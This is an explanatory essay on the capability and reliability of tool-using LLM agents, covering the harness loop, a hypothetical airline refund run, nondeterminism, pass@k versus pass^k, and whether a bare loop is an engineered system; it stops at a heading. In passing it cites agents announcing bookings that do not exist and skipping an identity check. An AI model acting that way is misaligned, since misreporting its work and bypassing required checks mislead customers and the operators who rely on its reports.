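# Capability and Reliability in LLM Agents That Use Tools

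## How an LLM agent uses tools

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. An LLM agent is an LLM that completes tasks by choosing and requesting actions through tools, such as searching a database, editing a file or paying a refund. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations that already use such agents to answer customers and write production code. People who build or buy an agent want to know whether it can do a job (its capability) and whether it will keep doing the job correctly (its reliability). Both questions concern a fairly simple mechanism, in which ordinary software reads the model's text, acts on it and returns the result to the model.

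### From text to action

On its own, the model can only produce text, so it cannot reach a booking system. It works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary between runs, puts the usual vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. For each new token, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a decoding procedure selects one. The selected token is added to the text, which the model then uses to compute scores for the next token.

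The reach comes from other software. A developer writes a description of each tool (its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes) and places the descriptions in the model's input. The model can then generate a tool call, which is a structured request that the surrounding software executes. For an airline it might look like this:

```
{"tool": "lookup_booking", "arguments": {"booking": "K7M2QX"}}
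```

A program reads the text the model writes, runs the matching database query and adds the answer to the model's input, so the model does not access the database directly.

The harness is all the software around the model that runs this exchange, supplies the input, executes tools and enforces limits. Many papers use the word "scaffold" instead. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms, while Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the software that adds tools, memory and other services. "Harness" in the broad sense covers both kinds of software.

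### The reactive loop

A cycle begins when the harness assembles the context, meaning the text that the model receives on that call: the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The model generates its output. If the output contains a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the result to the context, and the next cycle starts from this longer text. If there is no tool call, the harness treats the output as the final answer and stops. In outline:

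```
context = instructions + tool_descriptions + user_message
repeat up to max_steps times:
    output = model(context)
    context = context + output
    if output contains no tool call: return output
    result = execute(output.tool_call)
    context = context + result
return "stopped: step limit reached"
```

The outline follows the working code in *Basic Agentic Loop with Tool Calling*, a recipe from Temporal, a company that makes software for running long processes, but adds a limit on steps. Temporal's loop ends only when the model answers without calling a tool, so without a step limit it would keep running as long as the model kept requesting tools. The experiments in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used a limit of 10 cycles. A harness can also limit time, and Temporal's code allows 30 seconds for each model call and each tool call.

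This is a reactive loop: the model picks each next action from the current context, with no binding plan. It may write a plan early in the run, and the plan then sits in the context and influences later output, but no line of the loop compares the next tool call with it. (Some developers build harnesses that ask for a complete plan first and check it before executing any of it.)

Whether or not such a loop counts as a system in the engineering sense, it is compact enough to write in symbols, as Hydari and Iqbal do:

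```
S_r → Y_r → A_r → O_r → S_(r+1)
```

Here S_r is everything available to the agent in round r, Y_r is the model's output, A_r is the action the harness extracts from that output, and O_r is the observation that comes back. The observation depends on the outside world as well as on the action, so the same query can return a different answer an hour later.

### One refund, call by call

A hypothetical airline refund agent has four tools. It can look up a booking, read the refund policy, issue a refund and message the customer. Researchers test similar agents. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a simulated airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and gave the agent a written policy and 13 tools, six of which write to the database. The prompt for a later version, τ²-bench, lists tools such as `get_reservation_details`, `cancel_reservation` and `transfer_to_human_agents`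 (*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, 2026).

Suppose a customer writes that the airline has cancelled her flight, gives the booking code K7M2QX and asks for her money back. A successful run could go as follows.

| Model call | Tool call | Result that the harness returns | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `lookup_booking(K7M2QX)` | Customer paid $312 by card; airline cancelled the flight; no refund so far | Reads only |
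| 2 | `read_refund_policy(airline cancellation)` | Full refund to the original means of payment | Reads only |
| 3 | `issue_refund(K7M2QX, 312)` | Payment system accepts the refund | Changes the payment record and moves money |
| 4 | `message_customer("We have refunded $312 to your card.")` | Message sent | Puts a statement from the airline in front of the customer |
| 5 | None; the model writes a closing note | None | Ends the loop |

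The first two calls change nothing, so the harness could repeat them and would lose only time. The third is clearly a write. The fourth also has a lasting effect, though it is easy to class as mere text, because the airline cannot take the message back once the customer has read it.

The $312 in the third call comes from the first result. The model generated it again, token by token, as an argument to the refund call, and nothing in the loop checks that the two figures match. An airline that wants this check has to build it into the refund tool. In Yao and colleagues' simulated airline, the software enforces only some of the rules. It rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but the agent must work out how many bags the customer has to pay for.

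The harness executes every call under credentials the airline has issued, which determine the agent's privilege, meaning what it can read, change, spend or delete. The airline could let the lookup tool read every booking or only those of the customer in the conversation. It could cap refunds at $500 or set no cap. An instruction may make a very large refund unlikely, but only a limit in the tool or the credentials can rule one out. The harm a wrong write can do depends on such limits.

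A run's trajectory is the sequence of actions the agent takes, in this case looking up the booking, reading the policy, issuing the refund and sending a message. If the agent had read the policy before looking up the booking, the trajectory would have been different but the refund would have been the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) use "trajectory" to mean the complete record of a run, including the model's text and the tools' replies, which lets them find the exact token at which two runs diverge.

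### Why identical requests produce different runs

If the same customer sent the same message again, with the booking restored to its earlier state, the second trajectory might not match the first. The most familiar reason is sampling. The model's scores are not yet a choice. A formula turns them into probabilities, and the decoding procedure usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities:

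```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

In this formula z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that the developer controls. Hydari and Iqbal work through a customer-support example with only four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their probabilities at three temperatures are:

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
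|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1.0, which *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* gives as the default of most providers, this toy agent would begin with the lookup in about 64 out of 100 runs. The scores are made up, and a real tool name usually spans several tokens, but a full-sized model uses the same arithmetic. A sampled run can in principle be repeated, because the draws come from a pseudo-random number generator. A developer who fixes the generator's starting value (the seed), the model, the context and the numerical conditions gets the same tokens again.

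Developers who want repeatable runs often set the temperature to zero. The temperature formula is undefined at zero, so most software instead always selects the highest-scoring token. This removes the random draw, but runs can still differ because the scores often vary slightly from one run to the next.

Variation in a model's output starts with rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's scores come from a great many such sums. One common explanation for varying output is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) rejects this explanation for the calculations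 that generate text, noting that a graphics processor returns identical bits each time when it repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times.

The company instead traces most of the variation to server load. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch whose size varies with traffic, and the numerical routines split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is, which the sender cannot see or control. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also explains.

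Thinking Machines Lab tested this by asking one model (Qwen3-235B) for 1,000 answers at temperature zero to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". With routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 seconds with the faster of the company's two deterministic versions. How often batch size matters will vary with the prompt and the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small check with one prompt in which a batch of 8 changed the output from token 58 onwards, while batches of 32 and 128 left it unchanged.

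The remaining sources of variation lie outside the model. A flight listed as delayed at noon may be listed as cancelled at one o'clock, a database may time out, or a search may return a different passage of the policy. Hydari and Iqbal point out that setting a random seed cannot control this variation, and that a second run repeats the same experiment only if someone freezes or replays the tools' outputs.

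In a chatbot, most of these differences would only change the phrasing. In an agent they carry into later steps, because each token conditions the ones after it and each action determines what the model reads next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, two runs on the same fault typically diverged at the fifth token when the temperature was 1.0 and at the 56th when it was zero, which is still near the start. In a pair of runs at temperature zero, a different model produced the same reasoning for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the fault. These were open-weight models from 2025, but a small difference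 can affect later steps in this way in any model that conditions on its own earlier output.

Agents' actions outside programming also vary between identical runs. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested agents that place clinical orders by comparing sets of identical runs on the same case. With one model at a temperature above zero, the order values differed in 28 of the 43 sets in which the agent placed orders, including five sets that differed on the medication and three on the dose. Much of this variation was among failed runs. Across all the conditions tested, 38 sets had differing orders but the same pass-or-fail verdict, and in 36 of those every run failed.

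### Demonstrations, benchmarks and deployments

People see an agent's runs in three settings. The first is a demonstration, in which someone presents one or a few runs to show the agent doing a task. The presenter picks the task, its wording and the state of the tools. For example, an engineer might show colleagues the K7M2QX refund on a test database.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare agents under the same conditions. An evaluation harness is the software that runs the tasks, records each step and grades the result. Anthropic distinguishes it from the harness that runs the agent. The airline part of *τ-bench* has 50 tasks. In each, a second language model plays the customer, following a hidden script that specifies the customer's identity and request and allows only one correct outcome under the airline's policy. When the conversation ends, the evaluation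 harness compares the database with the correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise, regardless of the steps it took. Checking the database matters because an agent can announce a booking that does not exist. Anthropic uses the term "outcome" for whether the reservation is in the database.

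Deployment is the use of an agent for real work. The refund agent is deployed when paying customers write to it in their own words, its lookup tool reads the airline's live bookings, and its refund tool moves the airline's money. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes other demands that companies make in this setting, including control over which data each user's role can access, dependable behaviour for audits, and long interactions. Nobody resets the database between customers, so each run starts with the data as earlier runs left it.

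## What capability and reliability each claim

The run that refunded $312 on booking K7M2QX shows that the airline's agent can handle such a request, but not how often it would get refunds right over the next thousand customers. A capability claim means that an agent can succeed under stated conditions. Reliability claims are about the distribution of an agent's behaviour over repeated use, such as how often it succeeds, how much its runs differ and what it does in the runs that go wrong.

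One genuine success shows that an agent has a capability, but a failure doesn't show that the agent lacks it, because a different prompt, a better harness or a second attempt might have worked. People who measure capability therefore tend to look for an agent's best performance. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, a commentary on AI benchmarks, points out that Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, takes each model's highest result on each benchmark. To measure reliability, evaluators have to run the agent under the conditions of intended use and count every failure, rather than choose the setting where it performs best.

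The conditions can greatly change an agent's success rate. Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from the instructions of an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agent's success rate in the simulated airline fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. In a simulated shop, where the rules are closer to common sense, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Some capability measures include a success rate among the conditions. A time horizon, for example, is the length of task an agent completes at a stated rate, such as 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

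Both claims also depend on what counts as success. An agent in the simulated shop can score 1 for returning the right item even if it broke the policy by not asking the customer to confirm the return. Scoring 1 every time is good evidence that the agent reliably reaches the right outcome, but weaker evidence that it reliably follows the rules.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Researchers quantify the two claims using k attempts at the same task. Pass@k ("pass at k") is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. It comes from research on code generation, where a programmer can run automatic tests on several programs and keep one that works. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service, where an organisation needs the same request to go well every time. When k is 1, the two measures are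 equal, and most benchmarks report this value as accuracy or the success rate.

Whether to use capability or reliability depends largely on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A mathematician with a proof checker can let an agent try five times and keep a proof that passes, losing only some computing time. An airline can't do the same with refunds, because each attempt sends money to a customer.

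If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then:

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
pass^k = p^k
```

The evaluator does not know p. She runs the task n times, where n is at least k, counts c successes and estimates:

```
pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose the refund agent handles a request correctly in 3 of 5 runs. The 5 runs form 10 pairs. Both runs succeeded in 3 of those pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10, or 30%. Both runs failed in 1 pair, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. A benchmark's figure for each metric is the average of that metric's estimates over all its tasks.

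Substituting c/n for p in the simpler formulas, which would give 36% and 84%, overstates pass^k on average. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has a true pass^2 of 25%. If it is run twice, the shortcut gives 100% if both runs succeed (a quarter of the time), 25% if one does (half the time) and 0% if neither does, which averages 37.5%. Counting pairs gives 100% when both runs succeed and 0% otherwise, which averages the correct 25%. The estimate for any one task is still very rough. With five runs, the estimate of pass^5 can only be 0% or 100%, so it is informative only when averaged over many tasks.

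### Two agents that both score 60%

Suppose the airline is choosing between two agents. Agent A always succeeds on 60% of the test tasks and never succeeds on the rest. Agent B succeeds 60% of the time on every task. A benchmark that runs each task once will give both about 60%.

| Attempts (k) | Agent A, pass^k | Agent B, pass^k | Agent A, pass@k | Agent B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
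| 2 | 60% | 36% | 60% | 84% |
| 3 | 60% | 21.6% | 60% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 60% | 7.8% | 60% | 99.0% |

B is far more capable by pass@5, since it can do every task if it gets a few tries, but A is far more reliable by pass^5. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues draw the same contrast in the Princeton University paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). In their example, an inconsistent agent approves a refund request on three of five attempts and denies the identical request on the other two. They consider an agent like A much easier to manage, because its failures fall on a fixed set of tasks that the airline can debug or send to a person.

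This advantage depends on the airline finding out which tasks A fails. If A fails on every booking with two passengers, the airline can use a simple rule to send those bookings to staff. If no one can predict A's failures, 40% of the tasks go wrong every time, even when retried.

Real agents fall between A and B, the two extremes for any given average score. Pass^k can't exceed the average, because p^k is never larger than p, and it is lowest when the agent has the same success rate on every task. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time on each of two tasks, its pass^2 is 36%. If it succeeds 90% of the time on one and 30% on the other, its average is still 60%, but its pass^2 is 45%. A published pass^k therefore shows roughly where an agent falls between A and B.

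*τ-bench* and its successors provide several such figures. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated bank in which the agent has to search about 700 internal documents while it updates customers' accounts. Sierra, the company whose researchers built *τ-bench*, gives later results for the same tasks on its *τ-knowledge* page. CAR-bench tests voice assistants for cars.

| Agent and benchmark | Single-run score | k | Pass^k if every task were alike (as for B) | Reported pass^k |
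|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simulated shop (2024) | 61% | 8 | 2% | Under 25% |
| GPT-5.2, simulated bank | 25.5% | 4 | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, simulated bank | 37.4% | 4 | 2.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.2, car assistant | 68% | 3 | 31% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, car assistant | 67% | 3 | 30% | 58% |

In every row the agent is much more consistent than B would be, so it must have found some tasks much easier than others. It is also much less consistent than A would be. On the car tasks, GPT-5.2 leads by one point on single runs, but Claude Opus 4.6 leads by five on pass^3. On a benchmark with a few hundred tasks, differences of this size could be partly luck.

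Scores on the bank tasks have since risen. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. It ranks each model by one score. If that score is a single-run average, the leader's pass^4 could be anywhere from 7% to 51%.

Arachne Mag reports that GPT-5.5 Pro has a single-run score of about 78% and a pass^5 of about 29% on TaxBench, a benchmark of tax work. The pass^5 figure looks suspicious because it is almost exactly 0.78 to the fifth power. Either the model had nearly the same success rate on every task, which would be unusual, or someone calculated pass^5 by raising the average score to the fifth power, which gives the lowest value consistent with that average.

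### How many runs a reliability claim needs

One success is very weak evidence of reliability. At 95% confidence, an evaluator rejects any success rate that would produce a result at least this good less than 5% of the time. An agent's chance of succeeding on a single run is its success rate, so one successful refund rules out only rates below 5%.

More runs without a failure raise this floor. An agent with success rate r completes n independent runs in a row with probability r^n, so to support a claim of at least r the evaluator needs enough runs to bring r^n down to 0.05:

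```
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(r)
```

| Reliability claimed | Failures allowed by the claim | Runs needed, all successful |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a given level takes roughly 3 divided by that level in consecutive successes. The Princeton experiments repeated each task five times, and five successes out of five support a success rate of only about 55% on that task.

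Good agents also often fail the test. An agent whose true reliability is 99% completes 299 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time, and even an agent at 99.9% does so only 74% of the time. An evaluator can decide in advance to allow one failure, but then she needs 473 runs to support a claim of 99% reliability.

The cost is bearable for short tasks. A conversation in the simulated shop cost Yao and colleagues about 61 cents in 2024, including the simulated customer. At that price, 2,995 conversations would cost about $1,800, and the 299,572 needed for 99.999% reliability would cost about $183,000. Testing costs much more and takes much longer when each task takes an agent hours.

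All of these numbers are valid only if the runs are independent. Suppose the airline's engineers complete 299 test refunds in one afternoon, all with the same model version, policy text and payment software. If the payment company changes its date format the next week and the agent misreads the new one, the refunds will all fail. The tests could not have revealed this problem because they all used the old format. Runs of the same request at temperature zero are also often nearly identical, so 299 of them may provide much less information than 299 independent runs.

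The numbers also apply in service only if the test tasks represent the requests the agent will receive. If 2% of customers ask about a kind of ticket that the test set leaves out, and the agent always gets that kind wrong, its reliability in service can't exceed 98%, however many tests it passed. The pass^k metric in *τ-bench* is narrower. It measures reliability across different conversations about one request, because the customer's script and the database stay the same when evaluators repeat a task, and only the generated text varies.

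The choice of tasks and the number of repeats are separate decisions, as agents A and B show. If the evaluator draws a new task at random for every run, both agents succeed on 60% of runs and she can't tell them apart. If she runs only the K7M2QX task, 299 times, and A happens to be good at it, A looks perfect. She needs many tasks to estimate the average success rate, and several runs of each to learn whether an agent keeps failing the same tasks or fails now and then across all of them.

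### Karpathy's nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only one nine, while 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving programme from 2017 to 2022, called the development of self-driving cars a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said each further nine takes the same amount of work.

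Karpathy's evidence is his own experience with self-driving cars. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo took him for a self-driving ride around Palo Alto. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was nearly ready, but a decade later he still considered it unfinished. He estimated that his team at Tesla had gained two or three nines of reliability in five years, though he said he was unsure of the number. He expects the same gap between demonstration and product wherever failure has serious consequences, including in production software, where a mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Fortune (2025) also reported his warning that many companies exaggerate what their agents can do.

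If Karpathy is right, the failure rate falls by a factor of ten for each fixed block of work. That is rapid progress by most standards, but it looks slow in the success rate, because going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point. Even if each nine takes the same effort to build, confirming it takes ten times as many runs as confirming the one before, a difficulty Karpathy did not discuss. This increase supports Sierra's description of reliable completion of a whole task as "easy to demo and hard to measure".

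The idea that each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is an impression from one field, and it may not carry over to LLM agents. A car company can collect its failures from the road and fix them one by one, whereas an airline using a provider's model can change the harness but has little control over the model. But the provider can release a better model that removes many kinds of failure at once.

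### Whether enough capability makes the distinction redundant

One objection is that a capable enough agent will also be reliable, so reliability needn't be measured separately. This has some merit. Pass^k rises whenever an agent's success rates on individual tasks rise, and on the simulated bank, consistency improved more than the average score did. GPT-5.2's pass^4 was 36% of its single-run score, while GPT-5.5's was 55%. The way the agents searched the documents may have changed between the two tests, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the models. If this trend continues, agents might become reliable as they become more capable.

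Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only for an agent with perfect accuracy. Such an agent is consistent because it always succeeds, and it can truthfully state complete confidence every time. They compare this to fairness in classification, where a classifier that makes no errors can't make more errors about one group than another. Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do, and an agent that scores high on the benchmark's wording may do much worse when a customer phrases the request differently. Rabanser and colleagues add that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve, so perfect scores will remain rare on the tests that matter.

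The available measurements mostly support these claims. Princeton HAL's leaderboard *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent with 59.2% accuracy and another with 80.8%. Both score 0.65 for outcome consistency, where 1 means that each task always ends the same way. One agent can evidently be more than 20 points more accurate than another without being more consistent.

General ability is an even weaker guide. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of 15 model services on seven ordinary capability tests with their performance on seven parts of a banking task. The capability tests covered skills such as scientific reasoning and finding information in long texts, while the parts of the banking task included choosing the right action and recovering from errors. The capability tests predicted some of the differences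 in execution, but large gaps remained. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on all seven capability tests but lower on all seven parts of the banking task. For choosing actions, Gemini scored 39.7 and Claude scored 58.4.

A defender of the objection could reply that this only shows the capability tests to be poor tests of banking ability, and that an agent with real banking ability would be reliable at banking. That seems a fair reply to the study by Guo and colleagues, which measured how well models carry out a task but not how much repeated runs vary. But the reply also weakens the objection. If the only capability that guarantees reliability is near-perfect success at the task itself, then confirming that capability requires running the task many times, which is how one measures reliability.

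The Princeton reply also concedes too much. Perfect accuracy guarantees the same outcome every time, but Rabanser and colleagues' definition of reliability covers more than outcomes. They describe a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, and an airline agent that skips the identity check and then correctly changes a booking for someone who happens to be the real customer. If accuracy means reaching the right final state, an agent could do both and still be 100% accurate.

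No one can observe perfect accuracy either. An agent that completed all 50 of *τ-bench*'s airline tasks on one attempt each would have a perfect score, but if those tasks were a random sample of the airline's requests, the result would rule out only success rates below about 94%.

The reply leaves open how close to perfect an agent has to be before the distinction stops mattering in practice. With an average success rate of 60%, pass^5 can be anything from 7.8% to 60%. At 99.9%, it must be between 99.5% and 99.9%, so A and B perform almost identically over five attempts. But the difference becomes large again over many more attempts. If a thousand customers send the same request, an agent like B with a 99.9% success rate has only a 37% chance of getting all of them right.

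In *New Paper*, a blog post about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that people might tolerate unpredictable failures if they were rare enough. They estimate that reliability stops being an issue for high-stakes autonomous work at three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%), and they doubt that LLM agents are on course to reach that level. Like Karpathy, they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the last, so they reject a straight-line projection of their own data, which would have agents reach full reliability in three years.

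They don't derive the threshold from anything. For an airline with a million refund requests a year, three nines (99.9%) would leave 1,000 failures and five nines (99.999%) would leave 10. Whether 1,000 is too many depends on whether the typical failure is a clumsy message or a payment to the wrong card.

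## Whether a loop with tools counts as a system

An airline can count its agent's failures only if it can tell which runs failed. Engineers usually settle this in advance by specifying what a system is for and what it should do when something goes wrong. The reactive loop contains no such specification, so the same few lines of code could run a refund agent or a coding agent. A sceptic could say that such a loop isn't a system in the engineer's sense, and that nobody can call it reliable or unreliable until someone builds more around it.

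### Two senses of "system"

A model, a harness and four tools form a system in the minimal sense, which covers any set of interacting parts. In the engineering sense, a system also has a boundary, a specified function and defined behaviour under failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the main terms.

| Term | Definition | For the refund agent |
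|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The frontier between a system and its environment | Could enclose the model and harness, with the payment company outside |
| Function | What the system is intended to do | Pay customers the refunds they are due and no others |
| Correct service | Behaviour, as users perceive it, that implements the function | The customer receives $312 on her card |
| Error | A part of the system's state that may lead to a failure | The refund request contains $321 instead of $312 |
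| Failure | An event in which the service departs from correct service | The customer receives $321 |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | Customer after customer receives the right amount |

They define "system" broadly, as any entity that interacts with other entities. Their stricter requirements are in what they call a dependability and security specification, which limits how often and how severely the system may fail, given certain kinds of fault and a certain environment.

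The system boundary is partly a choice. If an engineer draws it around the model alone, the system produces text but does not issue refunds. *MedicalHarness* (2026) draws it more widely and defines an agent as a model together with a harness. Avižienis and colleagues intend their definitions to cover systems that include people, so the airline could also draw the boundary around both the agent and its refunds department.

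An agent that decides each step only after seeing the last result can still be an engineered system. In *On the Development of Reactive Systems*, Harel and Pnueli (1985) identified a broad class of systems whose behaviour is especially hard to describe. They called these systems "reactive", a broader term than "reactive loop". In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel (2009) explains that response to events dominates such systems, and gives the example of the electronics in the Lavi, an Israeli fighter aircraft.

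Harel asked the Lavi's engineers what happened when the pilot pressed a certain button. They found the answer on page 389 of one volume of the specification. He asked whether that was still true with a missile locked on a ground target, and someone found an exception on page 895 of the other volume. By the eighth or ninth question, even the air force, which was buying the aircraft, had no answer. Harel worried that a junior programmer working on a remote part of the code might end up deciding.

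His remedy was the statechart, a diagram that shows the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Its rules are exact enough for a computer to run. A fragment for refunds, written as a table, might be:

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requested | Payment company accepts | Refunded |
| Refund requested | Payment company refuses | With staff |
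| Refund requested | No reply within 30 seconds | Checking payment record |
| Checking payment record | Refund appears | Refunded |
| Checking payment record | No refund appears | With staff |

A bare loop replaces all five rules with one, which is to add the event to the context and call the model again. Reactive systems are a recognised kind of engineered system because engineers work out their responses in advance.

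### The sceptical argument

The sceptic's case has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers judge reliability against a specification of correct service.
2. A bare loop specifies only how the agent chooses its next action.
3. A bare loop therefore has no defined correct service to be reliable at.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, so the premise about specifications is slightly wrong. They treat the written specification as a description of that function, which may itself be faulty. Suppose the airline's policy sends every refund to the original means of payment, and a customer has since closed that card. An agent that follows the policy sends her money to a closed account. It has complied with the specification but still failed, because the policy is faulty. An agent with no written specification can also fail,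 for example by paying a stranger.

This correction helps the defender of the bare loop less than it might seem. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures judged this way can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise them only by their consequences. Two managers who disagree about whether a $50 goodwill payment was a mistake will report different failure rates for the same thousand runs. The airline can do without a written specification, but its staff then need another way to agree on what counts as correct.

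The premise about the loop holds for refunds but not in general, because a loop does have a service of its own, which is to execute the calls the model requests, return the results and stop properly. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to this with its valid completion rate, the share of runs that end normally and produce something the evaluator can grade, whether or not it is right. In tests of four general-purpose harnesses with several models on six benchmarks, the harness with the best task scores sometimes did not have the highest valid completion rate. A run can end normally without solving the task, or earn credit for the task despite ending abnormally.

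The conclusion is therefore too strong. A bare loop can be reliable or unreliable at running tools, but it lacks a definition of correct service for refunds, which has to come from outside the loop.

### Whether the prompt is a specification

The prompt is the obvious candidate for the agent's specification. The refund agent's prompt instructs it to refund customers in line with the airline's policy, and the policy sets out what each customer is owed. Engineers have long written specifications in ordinary prose, as the Lavi's two volumes show, so being prose shouldn't disqualify a prompt. No specification enforces itself, so it also doesn't matter that a prompt can't force the model to comply.

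Unlike an ordinary specification, a prompt is also an input to the thing it specifies. An engineer can reword a bridge's specification without changing the finished bridge, but rewording a prompt may change how the agent behaves on the next call. This makes it risky to use the prompt as the only standard of correctness, since every attempt to fix the agent's behaviour by rewording it also changes the standard. In their experiment with the missing policy, Yao and colleagues kept the standard separate from the prompt by grading the agent's runs against the same correct outcomes as before.

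Most prompts also leave out how to handle failures. A typical one describes the job but includes little about what to do if the payment company doesn't reply, or how many wrong refunds the airline will tolerate. In the Lavi project, a programmer might have filled such gaps by accident, but the program would then have done the same thing every time. In a bare loop, the model fills them during the run and may fill them differently for the next customer.

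The objection is partly right. A careful prompt can state the function, which is enough for people to judge whether a refund was correct. But for behaviour under failure to be defined, someone has to write down the responses to likely faults and then either program them into the harness or test that the model produces them.

### Whether a capable model needs the structure

A defender of the bare loop might answer that a good enough model will work out how to respond when a tool call fails. If a refund call times out, for example, the model can look up the payment before doing anything else. Models can do this, and Anthropic's *Building effective agents* lists planning and recovering from errors among the maturing abilities that have brought agents into production.

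Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reject this answer in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They use control theory to describe an agent as a feedback loop in which the harness is the controller and the model is a component. Because the model depends on the harness for everything it sees and remembers, they conclude that a better model may cause fewer problems but won't improve the response to them, which the harness determines.

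That goes too far. When the harness returns "payment timed out" as text, the model uses it to choose the next step, and a better model may well choose a better one. The argument is much stronger for faults that never reach the model. If the server running the harness crashes just after sending the refund request, the context is lost and the model isn't called again. Even a more capable model can't help until other software restarts the run and gives the model a record of what has already happened.

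A different objection is that structure can hold a strong model back. *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which code written in advance determines the order of model calls and tool calls, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable, and agents for open-ended tasks, whose steps can't be foreseen. A fixed workflow doesn't help a customer whose problem it doesn't cover. Giving an agent more tools can also hurt its performance. The position paper by Zhang and colleagues lists a case from Vercel, a web hosting company, in which an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when engineers cut its tools from 15 to two. Vercel reported these figures itself, and a single case is weak evidence.

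This objection applies mainly to structure that prescribes the model's steps. A $500 cap on refunds or a log of every tool call leaves the model free to choose its steps, and hardly hinders a strong model on ordinary requests. Some structure is also unavoidable, since harness builders have to choose how to select the parts of a long conversation that the model will see.

### One model with two harnesses

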